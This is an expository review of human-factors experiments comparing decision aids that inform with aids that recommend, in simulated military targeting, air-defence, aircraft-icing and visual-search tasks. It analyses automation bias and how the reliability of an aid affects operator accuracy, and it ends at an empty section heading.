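# Information automation and decision automation in simulated sensor-to-shooter and missile retargeting tasks

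## Aids that inform and aids that advise

Information automation and decision automation are two kinds of computer support for a person who has to choose an action. Information automation gathers, filters, integrates or highlights data and leaves the choice to the operator. Decision automation ranks the possible actions or recommends one. Armed forces have to choose between them when designing software for the sensor-to-shooter sequence, the steps from detecting a target to assigning a weapon against it. They face the same choice for retargeting, where an operator redirects a missile already in flight.

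A correct recommendation saves time and can fix a hurried operator's mistake. But recommendations can also be wrong, and people often follow them anyway. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without seeking or weighing contrary information. An operator who follows a wrong automated recommendation makes a commission error. Since 1990, researchers have tried to measure the benefits and harms together in laboratory simulations. In one, people matched friendly units to enemy units on a battlefield map. In another, they redirected Tomahawk cruise missiles.

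### Stages and levels

Much of this research describes its aids with a model that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. The model classifies aids by which steps in a person's handling of information they support. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, list four stages: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. Acquisition covers sensing and sorting, such as steering a radar towards part of the sky or hiding everything on a map except hostile vehicles. Analysis combines the readings into something the operator could not see directly, such as a predicted position or the diagnosis of a fault. At the selection stage the machine works out what to do, and at the implementation stage it carries out the chosen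 action.

Researchers often group acquisition and analysis together as information automation, and selection and implementation as decision automation. In the weapon-assignment experiments, the automation generally stops at selection, so the software ranks or recommends options and a person gives the order.

Within any one stage the machine can do a little or a lot. The usual yardstick for this comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people operate underwater vehicles by remote control. Their scale has ten levels. As Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated it, it runs roughly as follows:

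1. The human does everything unaided.
2. The computer lays out all the options.
3. The computer narrows them to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and afterwards informs the human.
8. The computer acts and informs the human only on request.
9. The computer acts and itself determines whether to inform the human.
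10. The computer decides and acts without the human.

Levels 2 to 4 are the ones that matter for advice. From level 5 upwards the scale is mostly about who carries out the action and who hears of it. The 2000 model kept the idea of levels but applied it to each stage separately, so a complete system has a profile of four levels instead of a single number. (Researchers who want a single number anyway combine stage and level into a rank order, the degree of automation.)

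The THAAD missile defence system is a fielded example of such a profile. THAAD (Terminal, originally Theater, High Altitude Area Defense) is a US Army system for intercepting ballistic missiles. According to the US Missile Defense Agency, its radar searches for objects, tracks them and discriminates among them, and its fire control component plans and executes intercept solutions. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo's ratings, which are judgements rather than measurements, put the automation relatively high for acquisition, analysis and selection, but low for implementation because a human keeps control over the execution of a specific action. This is consistent with the agency's description if the software carries out an engagement after a crew member has released it.

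THAAD is also a current system. Mack (2026), in *Pentagon boosting THAAD interceptor production with Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin deal*, reported agreements in August 2026 intended to quadruple production of its interceptors. If the 2007 rating still holds, THAAD crews work with decision automation, meaning the software works out an intercept before a person approves it. Human control over the launch then protects against a bad solution only to the extent that the crew can recognise it as bad.

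### One target and four batteries

An invented example makes the difference between informing and advising easier to see. An enemy rocket launcher has stopped at a road junction and will probably drive off in ten minutes. Destroying it takes at least six shells. Four friendly artillery batteries are in the area, and all their guns have a range of 24 kilometres. The raw data, meaning the underlying facts from which any aid would compute its output, are these:

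| Battery | Distance to target | Time until shells land | Shells left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 14 km | 6 min | 20 |
| Birch | 27 km | 5 min | 30 |
| Cedar | 19 km | 4 min | 8 |
| Dogwood | 11 km | 13 min | 40 |

An operator with only this table has to rule out Birch, which cannot reach the launcher, and Dogwood, which would fire too late. The operator then has to weigh Cedar's two-minute lead against Alder's larger stock of shells. Software can take over varying amounts of this work.

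| Form of support | On the screen | Left to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | All four batteries with their figures | Ruling out, comparing and choosing |
| Filtered list | Alder and Cedar, in alphabetical order, with their figures | Comparing two batteries and choosing |
| Ranked list | 1 Cedar, 2 Alder, 3 Dogwood, 4 Birch | Accepting the order or finding fault with it |
| Single recommendation | Engage with Cedar | Accepting or refusing |

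The ranking depends on a rule that somebody chose. This one ranks the batteries by earliest arrival and puts those that cannot do the job last. Given the same facts, a commander who cared more about keeping shells in reserve for a second salvo would put Alder first.

Suppose Cedar has only two shells left, and the screen shows the new figure but the aid still uses the old one. Alder is now the right choice. An operator comparing rows in the raw data will probably see the 2. The filtered list wrongly keeps Cedar, but it shows Cedar's figures next to Alder's, so an operator who compares the two also has a fair chance of noticing. But an operator can accept the recommendation to engage with Cedar in one click, without reading the ammunition column.

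If the software also had Alder's position wrong and dropped Alder from the list, the filter would do more harm, because the operator would see only Cedar, and a list with one entry is effectively a recommendation. How much harm a faulty information aid does depends on whether it still shows the right answer.

This is also why an aid that narrows a list is hard to classify. Taking Birch off the list only requires comparing distance with range, which looks like analysis. But it also removes an option, and narrowing the options is level 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the aid shares in the decision. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo classify an aid as decision automation if it attaches values to possible courses of action, which information automation typically does not do. Information automation may still suggest courses of action, as long as it does not commit to one. In the sensor-to-shooter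 experiment, which used the same distinction, a list of possible pairings with their distances counted as information automation, and a prioritised list counted as the lowest level of decision automation.

By that test, the alphabetical list of Alder and Cedar informs, but a list of the "top two" batteries would advise even if it held the same names, because the software must have scored all four to find them. Readers can therefore tell little about the kind of aid from the length of its list, and two experiments with software described as narrowing the options may have tested different kinds of aid.

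### How experimenters make an aid wrong

The aid in an experiment often needs no real intelligence, because the experimenter can script both the right answer for each trial and what the screen will show. The experimenter can therefore set the aid's reliability, which is the share of trials on which its output is correct. At 80 percent reliability, 40 of 50 trials show correct output and the other ten are wrong-advice trials, on which the aid keeps working but its output is incorrect. The sensor-to-shooter experiment used reliabilities of 80 and 60 percent. Nothing on the screen marks a wrong-advice trial, but in a well-built task the operator can find the error by checking the raw data.

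Accuracy is the share of trials on which the operator makes the right choice, and decision time usually runs from the appearance of the problem to the response. The experimenter should report both separately for trials with correct output and trials with wrong output. Routine performance is the joint performance of operator and aid while the aid is correct. An average over all trials would mix it with performance on the wrong-output trials, which are fewer, and could hide a bad result on them. The experimenter also needs people who do the same trials without any aid, since a low score on a wrong-output trial might only mean that the problem was difficult.

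*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports an experiment that used all of these measures, with a task from process control instead of weapons. Fifty-six engineering students, in four groups of 14, supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule and repaired its faults. The first group had no aid. The second had software that diagnosed each fault and left the rest to the student, which is information automation. The third group's software also listed the actions to take. The fourth group's software did all of this and carried out the actions once the student had confirmed the diagnosis and plan.

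Tank levels, flow readings and history graphs stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, then appeared for ten seconds, so the computer recorded what each student had checked. A diagnosis counted as correct if the student's first repair order was right. The time score was the time from the alarm to the correct order. Another score was the total number of seconds the oxygen level was outside its target range.

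Over three 40-minute blocks, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly. It then misdiagnosed one more fault at the end of the third block, for an overall reliability of about 95 percent. The researchers had told the students that the aid was good but not perfect, and had warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. Even so, 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so the fault itself was not hard to identify.

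Eleven of those 18 students had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was false, but they still ordered the wrong repair. Automation bias therefore has to include failing to weigh information as well as failing to look for it.

The three aids did not differ reliably on this test. Six students followed the wrong diagnosis with the diagnosis-only aid, seven with the aid that listed actions, and five with the aid that also carried them out. This is weak evidence that the stage of automation makes no difference, because each student met only one wrong diagnosis and groups of 14 could reveal only a very large effect. Every group also received the same planted error, a false diagnosis, which is an error of analysis, and none received a true diagnosis with a bad recommendation.

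The aid's error rate also affects what an experiment can show. A single error after a long run of correct output tests people who have had no reason to doubt the aid, but it gives the experimenter only one yes-or-no answer per person. An error on every fifth trial gives far more data, but from people who have learned that the aid makes mistakes. In earlier studies with the same kind of task, which Manzey and colleagues review, people who had never seen the aid fail, for instance during training, were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without checking them properly. Results at 80 percent reliability may therefore understate how readily operators would follow an aid that is wrong one time in a thousand.

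### Wrong advice and breakdown

Manzey and colleagues then removed the aid, and in a last block all the students diagnosed and managed six faults by hand, as they had in the first block. Researchers call performance after an aid has stopped working altogether "return to manual". This time the kind of aid made a difference. Students whose software had only diagnosed faults or listed actions kept the oxygen level in range considerably better than in their first manual block, presumably because of practice, while students whose software had carried out the repairs did slightly worse than in their first block. The effect was small and appeared only in the oxygen score. The share of correct diagnoses did not change significantly, and diagnosis became faster overall.

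The amount of automation made no detectable difference to the students' performance when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, but the most automated group did worse when there was no aid. Researchers call both events "automation failure", though they place different demands on the operator. An operator whose aid has stopped knows it, and needs enough skill and understanding of the situation to carry on alone. When the advice is wrong, the operator first has to notice the error. In the artillery example, a blank screen would use up some of the operator's ten minutes. An operator who followed a confident recommendation of Cedar would send two shells where six were needed, and the launcher would drive away.

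Trials in which the aid gives wrong advice are the more direct test of whether an aid should inform or advise. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo hold that designers can automate acquisition and analysis to a very high level, but should keep decision automation moderate unless they can guarantee perfect reliability, which is rarely possible. Their position rests on the empirical claim, which could be false, that moving from informing to advising improves routine performance but causes larger losses when the aid is wrong.

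Even if it does, advice may still be worth having, and simple arithmetic shows when. Write *r* for reliability, *A* for the operator's accuracy when the aid is correct and *B* for accuracy when it is wrong. Overall accuracy is then

*rA* + (1 − *r*)*B*.

In an invented example, operators with an advising aid choose correctly on 95 percent of trials when the advice is right and 40 percent when it is wrong. With an informing aid, the figures are 88 and 70 percent. Compared with the informing aid, the advising aid raises accuracy by 7 points when its advice is right and lowers it by 30 when its advice is wrong, so the two break even at a reliability of about 81 percent. At 90 percent reliability, operators choose correctly on 89.5 percent of trials with the advising aid and 86.2 percent with the informing aid. At 60 percent reliability, the figures are 73 and 80.8 percent.

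This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If mistakes made when the advice is wrong are twice as bad as others, because some of them lead to firing on friendly troops, the break-even point rises to about 90 percent.

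## The first comparisons: aircraft identification, icing and target search

Crocoll and Coury (1990), in *Status or recommendation*, compared the two kinds of aid in an air-defence task. Participants looked at an aircraft, worked out whether it was friendly, hostile or unknown, and chose whether to fire. They had spent three training sessions learning 10 friendly and 10 hostile aircraft, how to tell when an aircraft was unknown, and two rules of engagement. The "tight" rule allowed them to fire only on hostile aircraft, while the "free" rule also allowed them to fire on unknown ones. The right response therefore depended on the aircraft's identity and the rule in force:

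| Aircraft | Tight rule | Free rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Fire | Fire |
| Unknown | Hold fire | Fire |
| Friendly | Hold fire | Hold fire |

In a fourth session, the researchers tested four groups: one with no aid, one that saw the aircraft's status, one that saw a recommendation, and one that saw both. The aids were correct on 96 percent of trials, leaving eight of 200 trials with wrong advice. Galster and Parasuraman reviewed the results in a conference paper in Vincenzi (2004), *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference*.

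Over all trials, every group chose correctly more than 96 percent of the time, and the groups did not differ significantly. The three groups with an aid responded faster than the group without one, but about as fast as each other. A recommendation therefore saved no more time than a status cue. The groups differed only on the eight trials where the aid was wrong:

| Aid | Correct decisions when the aid was wrong |
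|---|---|
| Status only | 95% |
| Status and recommendation | 86% |
| Recommendation only | 80% |

People with only a recommendation still made the right decision on four out of five trials where the advice was wrong, so Crocoll and Coury's suspicion that they had followed it blindly is too strong as a description of the whole group. They had trained for three sessions on a task that people could do almost perfectly without help, which put them in a good position to notice a mistake. The effect on the overall score was also tiny. Errors on wrong-advice trials made up 0.8 percent of all the recommendation group's trials, against 0.2 percent for the status group. That is about six more wrong decisions per thousand aircraft, although in air defence each one might mean shooting down a friendly aircraft or letting a hostile one through.

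Part of the gap may come from the rules of engagement, because a wrong status sometimes still leads to the right action, while a wrong recommendation always gives the wrong one. For example, if the aid labels an unknown aircraft "hostile" under the free rule, an operator who believes it will correctly fire. One of the three identities can be mistaken for another in six ways, and under either rule two of the six leave the right action unchanged.

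Suppose the aid's errors fell evenly on all six, and both groups accepted wrong output equally often. The recommendation group's score of 80 percent would then mean that people accepted 20 percent of the wrong output. The same rate would give the status group a score of about 87 percent. It scored 95, so on these assumptions the rules explain a little under half of the 15-point gap, and the rest would reflect a real difference in how people used the two aids. If the researchers chose only status errors that changed the right action, the rules explain none of the gap.

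Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo cite this experiment as evidence that imperfect advice does more harm than imperfect information. The result points that way, but it rests on eight trials, and Galster and Parasuraman's review doesn't report the group sizes or a statistical test of the difference on those trials.

### Ice on the wings or the tail

An operator in the aircraft task could see the aircraft and check the aid against it. Pilots flying in icing conditions often have much less information. Ice on the wings or the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the tail, changes how an aircraft handles and can make the iced surface stall, or abruptly lose lift. A pilot normally recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, and from a tailplane stall by pulling back on the controls and reducing flap. Because these remedies are roughly opposite, a pilot who misjudges where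 the ice is can make things worse.

*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a research programme to build software that would estimate the effect of ice on an aircraft and inform the crew. The researchers surveyed regional airline pilots, and 93 percent of the 386 who replied said they detected ice mainly by looking for it, even though they cannot see every surface from the cockpit and may see very little at night. The programme's human factors group then had to choose between a status display, which would show where the ice was, and a command display, which would tell the pilot how to respond.

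Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared the two in a simulator. They randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine: a baseline group with no aid, a status group and a command group. Each pilot flew 20 instrument approaches, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The simulator moved and reproduced physical symptoms of icing, such as shaking in the airframe or the controls, so even the baseline group had some evidence of icing. The researchers also varied how familiar the icing condition was, when the icing began and the use of the autopilot.

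The aids were right 70 percent of the time, which works out at 14 correct and six incorrect approaches per pilot. Both displays improved the pilots' handling of the ice when they were correct, and both made it worse than the baseline group's when they were wrong. Bragg and colleagues give the stall rates, with the status and command groups combined:

| Condition | Stalls |
|---|---|
| No aid | 30% |
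| Aid correct | 18% |
| Aid wrong | 89% |

The loss from wrong output was about five times the gain from correct output, so an aid would have to be right about 83 percent of the time to match having no aid. With an aid that was right 70 percent of the time, pilots would stall on about 39 percent of approaches, against 30 percent without one. Pilots without an aid avoided a stall most of the time using only what they could see and feel, so the wrong displays must have led pilots to disregard or misread evidence that was good enough to act on.

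Sarter and Schroeder report that wrong output was more harmful on the command display than on the status display, and also when the icing condition was unfamiliar. The difference between displays is in the same direction as in Crocoll and Coury's result, but the combined stall rate limits how large it can have been. If the two groups flew equal numbers of approaches with wrong output, and the command group stalled on every one, the status group must have stalled on about 78 percent to produce an average of 89. The displays therefore differed by at most 22 points, while wrong output raised stalls by at least 48 points over the baseline with either display.

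A wrong status display was much more dangerous in the icing task than in the air-defence task, where people with a wrong status cue still made 95 percent of decisions correctly, probably because they could look at the aircraft. A pilot who reads that the ice is on the wings cannot look back at the tailplane and can check only by the feel of the controls. Pilots who believed either display also had little choice about what to do. A pilot who accepts "tailplane ice" and knows the procedure will do the same thing as one who accepts the command to carry it out.

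Sarter and Schroeder advise designers that, unless a decision aid is perfectly reliable, status displays may be preferable in high-risk fields such as space flight, medicine and process control, because their benefits are more robust and they seem less vulnerable to automation bias. Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, suggest that a command display may be better when a pilot has to respond immediately, as in a stall, even if some of the responses will be wrong. They prefer a status display when a wrong action would have very severe consequences or the pilot has more time.

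These criteria conflict in the case the experiment simulated, because a stall on approach is urgent and a wrong response to it can be fatal. A more useful rule, based on the stall rates, is that an icing aid that is wrong on three approaches out of ten is dangerous with either display, and improving its accuracy, or telling pilots when it is likely to be wrong, would matter more than the choice of display.

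### Finding a target in two and a half seconds

Galster and colleagues found a different pattern in three experiments on visual search. Participants had 2.5 seconds to report whether a known target was present among distractors. The researchers kept this basic task the same and changed the aids, so the experiments are easier to compare with each other than with work from other laboratories.

In the 2001 experiment, people searched for a target among 10 or 20 distractors, either unaided or with a cue to the target's location. Galster and Parasuraman class this cue as information automation. A wrong cue made people less accurate than a correct one, but only with 20 distractors. It also slowed their correct responses and led to more timeouts, mostly in the larger display. One would expect this pattern if people could still search the smaller display in time after the cue had sent them to the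 wrong place.

Galster, Bolia and Parasuraman then added an advice cue, "fire" or "no fire", modelled on Crocoll and Coury's recommendation, and a harder display with 30 distractors. Participants searched with no aid, with each cue alone, and with both cues, shown either together or in separate places. Compared with no aid, both kinds of cue raised accuracy when correct and lowered it when wrong. But the difference in accuracy between correct and wrong cues was larger for location than for advice, the reverse of what the aircraft and icing experiments had found.

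The result shows that people's accuracy depended more on the location cue than on the advice cue. Galster and Parasuraman describe it as greater harm from wrong information, but the difference between trials with right and wrong cues combines the gain over no aid when the cue is right with the loss when it is wrong. A location cue that helped a lot when right could produce a larger difference even if it did no more harm than advice when wrong.

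In the last experiment, 24 people searched among 10, 20 or 30 distractors, and the researchers varied reliability between groups, at 90, 70 or 50 percent. If the groups were equal, each had only eight people. Accuracy compared with searching unaided came out as follows:

| Reliability | Location cue | Advice cue |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Higher | Higher |
| 70% | Higher | About the same |
| 50% | Higher | Lower |

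The location cue helped at every level of reliability, and people were consistently more accurate with it than with the advice cue. The advice cue alone barely differed from no aid, and people responded about as fast with it as without it at all three levels. With the location cue, they responded faster as reliability rose. The combined cue did poorly at low reliability, even though its location cue was useful by itself. Adding advice seems to have reduced the location cue's benefit, whereas adding status to a recommendation had improved decisions on Crocoll and Coury's wrong-advice trials.

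The results of the last two experiments are compatible. At 50 percent reliability, overall accuracy is the average of accuracy with a correct cue and accuracy with a wrong one. For that average to exceed unaided accuracy, the location cue must have raised accuracy when it was correct by more than it lowered accuracy when it was wrong. A cue that is wrong half the time can therefore improve overall accuracy even if people are much less accurate when it is wrong than when it is correct.

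### Equal percentages and unequal information

In the last experiment, the experimenters set the same reliability percentage for both cues, but that percentage means different things for a yes-or-no answer and for a position on a screen. The result therefore does not establish that unreliability matters less for information than for advice.

The target was present on half the trials, so an advice cue that is right 50 percent of the time is no better than guessing. A location cue that picked one of 21 objects at random would be right less than 5 percent of the time, so one that is right 50 percent of the time is right more than ten times as often as chance.

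Information theory offers a common unit. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An advice cue with reliability *r*, equally reliable for "fire" and "no fire", supplies

1 + *r* log₂ *r* + (1 − *r*) log₂(1 − *r*)

bits about whether the target is present, which falls to zero at *r* = 0.5. For a location cue, take a display with one target and 20 distractors, and suppose that the cue marks the target with probability *r* and otherwise marks a distractor at random. It then supplies

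log₂ 21 + *r* log₂ *r* + (1 − *r*) log₂((1 − *r*)/20)

bits about where the target is. The last column of the table below assumes that a person inspects objects one at a time, starting with the marked one, and never inspects the same object twice. Without a cue, such a person would inspect 11 objects on average before reaching the target.

| Reliability | Advice cue | Location cue | Average number of objects inspected with location cue |
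|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 3.49 bits | about 2 |
| 70% | 0.12 bits | 2.21 bits | about 4 |
| 50% | 0 bits | 1.23 bits | about 6 |

The two columns list bits of information about different questions, and participants only had to report whether a target was present. But finding the target answers that question, so a cue that shortens the search helps with the report too. Even at 50 percent reliability, the location cue almost halves the search on trials with a target. In this simple model, the advice cue at 90 percent reliability provides less than half as much information as the location cue at 50 percent.

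The two cues also differ in how easily a person can check them. When the location cue marks an object, a person can tell at a glance whether it is the target. To check advice of "no fire", they have to search the whole display, which the cue was meant to spare them. In 2.5 seconds, many people probably could not both verify the advice and follow it, and if they ignored it, they would do about as well as without an aid. This fits the weak effect of the advice cue on accuracy and response time.

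### When there was no target to mark

When there is no target, a location cue has nothing correct to point to, and what it does on those trials affects the comparison. Galster and Parasuraman do not describe this in their review, but the cue cannot have marked an object on every trial. Half the trials had no target, so its reliability over all trials could not have exceeded 50 percent, and the researchers tested groups at 70 and 90 percent.

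In one of the two remaining possible designs, the researchers counted reliability only over trials with a target, and the cue marked a distractor on the others. The mark would then give no information about whether a target was present until the person looked at the marked object. In the other design, the cue usually stayed off when there was no target, and its absence counted as correct. Whether a mark appeared would then indicate whether there was a target, and its position would show where. At 90 percent reliability, the location cue would supply nearly all the information the advice cue did, plus the target's position, so the study would be comparing a cue that gave more information with one that gave less.

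Under both designs, a location cue with 50 percent reliability marks the target on half the trials that contain a target, which is a quarter of all trials. On those trials a person can be certain of the answer after a single look, which an advice cue with the same reliability never allows. The location cue's advantage at 50 percent therefore does not show that people cope better with unreliable information than with unreliable advice.

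The model does not explain the harm that wrong location cues did in the experiment with both kinds of cue. A person who looks at a marked distractor and then searches the rest loses the time of one inspection. Suppose people can inspect ten objects in 2.5 seconds. With one target among 20 distractors, they would find it on about 48 percent of trials unaided and 45 percent after a wrong mark. If the actual loss was larger, people must not have continued with a normal search. Some may have seen that the marked object was not the target and concluded that there was no target. Others may have taken the marked object for the target without looking carefully.

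Both would be automation bias in response to information, with no recommendation involved. More recently, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) reported a similar problem with augmented-reality headsets, which superimpose graphics on the wearer's view. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* tested imperfect cues for visual search. As its title indicates, the cues made searches fast and accurate but were sometimes too compelling.

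A fairer test would derive both cues from the same scripted judgement. If the software placed a target at a certain spot, one group would see the spot and the other would see "fire", and when the software was wrong, both cues would reflect the same mistake. The icing experiment came closest to this. Each location of ice has its own remedy, so a status display and a command display that are right equally often give a trained pilot nearly the same information. Crocoll and Coury's status cue contained slightly more information than their recommendation, because a person who knows the rule can work out the right action from an aircraft's identity, but cannot always work out the identity from the action. The search experiments had by far the largest mismatch in information between the two cues, so their results are the hardest to attribute to the difference between informing and advising.

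### Why the search results differ

Galster and Parasuraman attribute the disagreement to differences between the tasks. Search is mostly perception, and a person can respond as soon as the target appears or the search is complete. A pilot dealing with ice has to diagnose the problem and weigh the risks of possible responses, which in Sarter and Schroeder's simulation often took more than 65 seconds from the first ice. They argue that wrong automation does the most harm at whichever stage contains the hard part of the task. A wrong location cue therefore does more harm than wrong advice in a search, where locating the target is the hard part, but wrong advice does more harm in diagnosis or weapon assignment, where the hard part comes later.

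The task explanation is plausible and fits the direction of all three sets of results. But the difference in information predicts the same result for the search task, because the cue that takes over the hard part of a search also supplies the most information. The experiments cannot separate the two explanations. Testing the task explanation would require an advice cue as informative as the location cue, or a location cue so vague that it supplied no more information than the advice, such as one that marked only half of the screen.

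On either explanation, the search results contradict a simple trade-off in which advice helps more than information when it is right and harms more when it is wrong. Performance depended more on the location cue, which gave information, than on the advice cue, which brought little benefit even when it was right nine times out of ten. The aircraft and icing experiments support only the claim about harm, since wrong advice did more harm than wrong information in both. Correct recommendations did not speed up Crocoll and Coury's participants any more than correct status cues did, and Sarter and Schroeder report better handling with both displays but no further advantage for commands.

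Accuracy in the aircraft task was already so high that advice could hardly improve it. All three tasks also had few possible responses, so once people knew what was on the screen or where the ice was, a recommendation saved them very little thinking. A recommendation should save much more when the operator has to compare many combinations of targets and weapons, as in the problems Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman used to extend this work.

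## Choosing a target and a weapon: the sensor-to-shooter simulation

In *Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) gave 18 people a harder task than deciding whether to fire. Using a map of a simulated battlefield, each person identified the most dangerous enemy unit and picked a friendly unit to attack it. The researchers compared one form of information automation with three forms of decision automation, and set the aids' reliability at 80 or 60 percent. Crocoll and Coury had tested only one form of recommendation at one reliability, so their finding might not have applied to other forms or reliabilities.

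The experiment was one of a series. Rovira, Zinni and Parasuraman (2002) had studied automation in people doing several tasks at once, and McGarry, Rovira and Parasuraman (2003) had compared short and long sessions. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012) later ran a version of the same simulation with 100 people. The military interest was in speed, and in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo present decision aids as a way to shorten the sensor-to-shooter sequence. They use the 2007 experiment as their main evidence on how to design these aids.

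### The map and the rules

The display had three windows. The terrain view, on the right, was a flat map with enemy units in red, friendly battalions in yellow, friendly artillery in green and one friendly headquarters in blue. Participants saw the aid's output and made their choice in the task window. The third window held a communications module.

The 2012 version put three enemy units, three battalions and six artillery units on the map. Parasuraman and colleagues list its rules, which the researchers drew up with advice from military experts:

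1. Only artillery can engage an enemy unit.
2. The enemy unit must be within 20 kilometres of the artillery unit.
3. The artillery unit closest to an enemy unit has the highest priority.
4. If two artillery units are equally close to one enemy unit, or one artillery unit is equally close to two enemy units, the unit closest to headquarters comes first.

Participants had ten seconds to decide before a new map appeared. Three enemy units and six artillery units make 18 possible pairings, so a guess would be correct about once in 18 trials, compared with once in two for a choice between "fire" and "hold fire". The battalions could not engage anything and only made the map busier.

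The definition of "most dangerous" is slightly unclear. In their general description, Parasuraman and colleagues treat enemy units closer to headquarters as more dangerous. Under the numbered rules, the distance between artillery and enemy comes first, and distance to headquarters only breaks ties. The two definitions can lead to different targets, and the example below follows the numbered rules.

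### One trial with four aids

Suppose the units on the map are these distances apart, in kilometres:

| | Enemy E1 | Enemy E2 | Enemy E3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery A1 | 18 | 25 | 32 |
| Artillery A2 | 14 | 27 | 29 |
| Artillery A3 | 10 | 10 | 18 |
| Artillery A4 | 28 | 14 | 28 |
| Artillery A5 | 28 | 13 | 22 |
| Artillery A6 | 26 | 22 | 35 |
| Headquarters | 32 | 26 | 39 |

Seven pairings are within range. A3 is the closest artillery unit to both E1 and E2, 10 kilometres from each. E2 is closer to headquarters, so the right answer is to engage E2 with A3. A person without an aid has no table and has to judge these distances by eye.

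The information aid listed possible pairings with figures such as the distance between the units and the distance from headquarters. An operator using it would look down the column for the smallest number, find 10 twice, compare 26 with 32 and choose E2–A3.

The lowest form of decision automation listed all the pairings in order of priority, with E2–A3 at the top. The medium form gave only the best three, which here would be E2–A3, E1–A3 and E2–A5. The highest form gave the single best choice, E2–A3. With every form, the operator still made the selection and could reject the aid's output.

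The information aid already removes most of the operator's work, because it replaces judging distances on a map with comparing numbers. The software only has to sort the rows of the aid's list to produce the prioritised one. If wrong output harms decisions much more with the sorted list than with the unsorted one, the sorting itself could be the reason.

But the missing figures could also have caused the harm. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo point out that the information aid did not hide the raw data from the operator, which suggests that the decision aids did, at least in part. In the 2012 version, participants saw only a pairing such as "E2–A3" and had to click an "Information" button to see the distances behind it. Comparing a list with figures to a ranking without them changes two things at once, so it cannot show whether the ranking or the lack of figures did the harm.

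### One fault, four wrong outputs

The way the researchers made each aid wrong matters just as much. Suppose the software has the distance between A3 and E2 as 16 kilometres instead of 10, while the map still shows both units in their true positions. The same fault would then spoil all four outputs:

| Aid | Output with the fault | Where the right pairing appears |
|---|---|---|
| List with distances | Seven pairings, with E2–A3 at 16 km | In the list, with a false figure |
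| Prioritised list | E1–A3 first | In fifth place |
| Top three | E1–A3, E2–A5, E2–A4 | Nowhere |
| Best choice | E1–A3 | Nowhere |

An operator who took the first choice from any of these would send A3 against E1 and leave alone the enemy unit closer to headquarters. To notice the mistake, the operator would have to see on the map that E1 and E2 are equally far from A3. With errors like this, a difference in accuracy between the aids would reflect how readily people accepted each kind of output.

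A different fault would make the comparison unfair. If the software listed the distance between A1 and E1 as 15 kilometres instead of 18, the list would be wrong, but its figures would still lead to the right choice, E2–A3. Even an operator who never looked at the map would choose correctly. The air-defence task had a similar weakness, because a wrong status could still lead to the right action.

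Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo do not say which kind of error the researchers put into the information aid's list. If many of the errors were harmless, the aid would have looked safe for a reason unrelated to how people use information.

### Accuracy and speed

When the aids were correct, they made people more accurate, and the decision aids helped more than the information aid. The benefit grew with the level of decision automation, from the prioritised list to the top three to the single best choice. Correct decision automation also made decisions significantly faster.

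Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report that when the output was wrong, accuracy fell drastically with all three decision aids but not with the information aid. This experiment therefore showed both the benefit and the harm in the trade-off, whereas the aircraft and icing experiments had shown only the harm.

Wrong advice reduced accuracy more when the aid was right 80 percent of the time than when it was right 60 percent. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo call this a paradox of decision automation and attribute it to people relying too much on an aid that rarely fails.

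This finding does not show that the less reliable aid is safer. Over 100 trials, an aid with 60 percent reliability gives wrong advice 40 times, and one with 80 percent reliability gives it 20 times. Wrong advice from the more reliable aid would cause more mistakes in total only if each instance did more than twice as much harm. Even then, the more reliable aid would have given correct advice on 20 more trials. The finding does mean that halving the number of wrong recommendations should remove less than half of the harm they cause.

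### Did wrong information do any harm?

The two main accounts of the results differ on whether wrong output from the information aid did harm. According to the abstract of the 2007 paper, wrong output did more harm with the three decision aids than with the information aid at the higher reliability, but it did harm with both kinds of automation at the lower reliability. In their review of the same year, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe harm only with decision automation, and they do not limit this finding to either level of reliability.

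The abstract is the better guide because it summarises the experiment itself and separates the two levels of reliability. The review's statement probably describes the 80 percent condition, or an average dominated by it. Parasuraman was an author of both, so the discrepancy is more likely a difference of emphasis in a short summary than a disagreement over the data.

According to the review, people can use an information aid without loss of performance even if it is wrong on two trials in five, but according to the abstract, they can do so only if the aid is fairly reliable. A designer who expected poor sensor data or an immature algorithm could not rely on this experiment to show that listing the options is safe.

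It also complicates the paradox. If the extra harm from decision automation was smaller at 60 percent reliability, people may have become more wary of the recommendations. Alternatively, people with the information aid may have started to make more mistakes, which would narrow the gap between the two kinds of aid even if nobody became more careful. Judging by the abstract, those mistakes probably contributed.

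### The same task with 100 people

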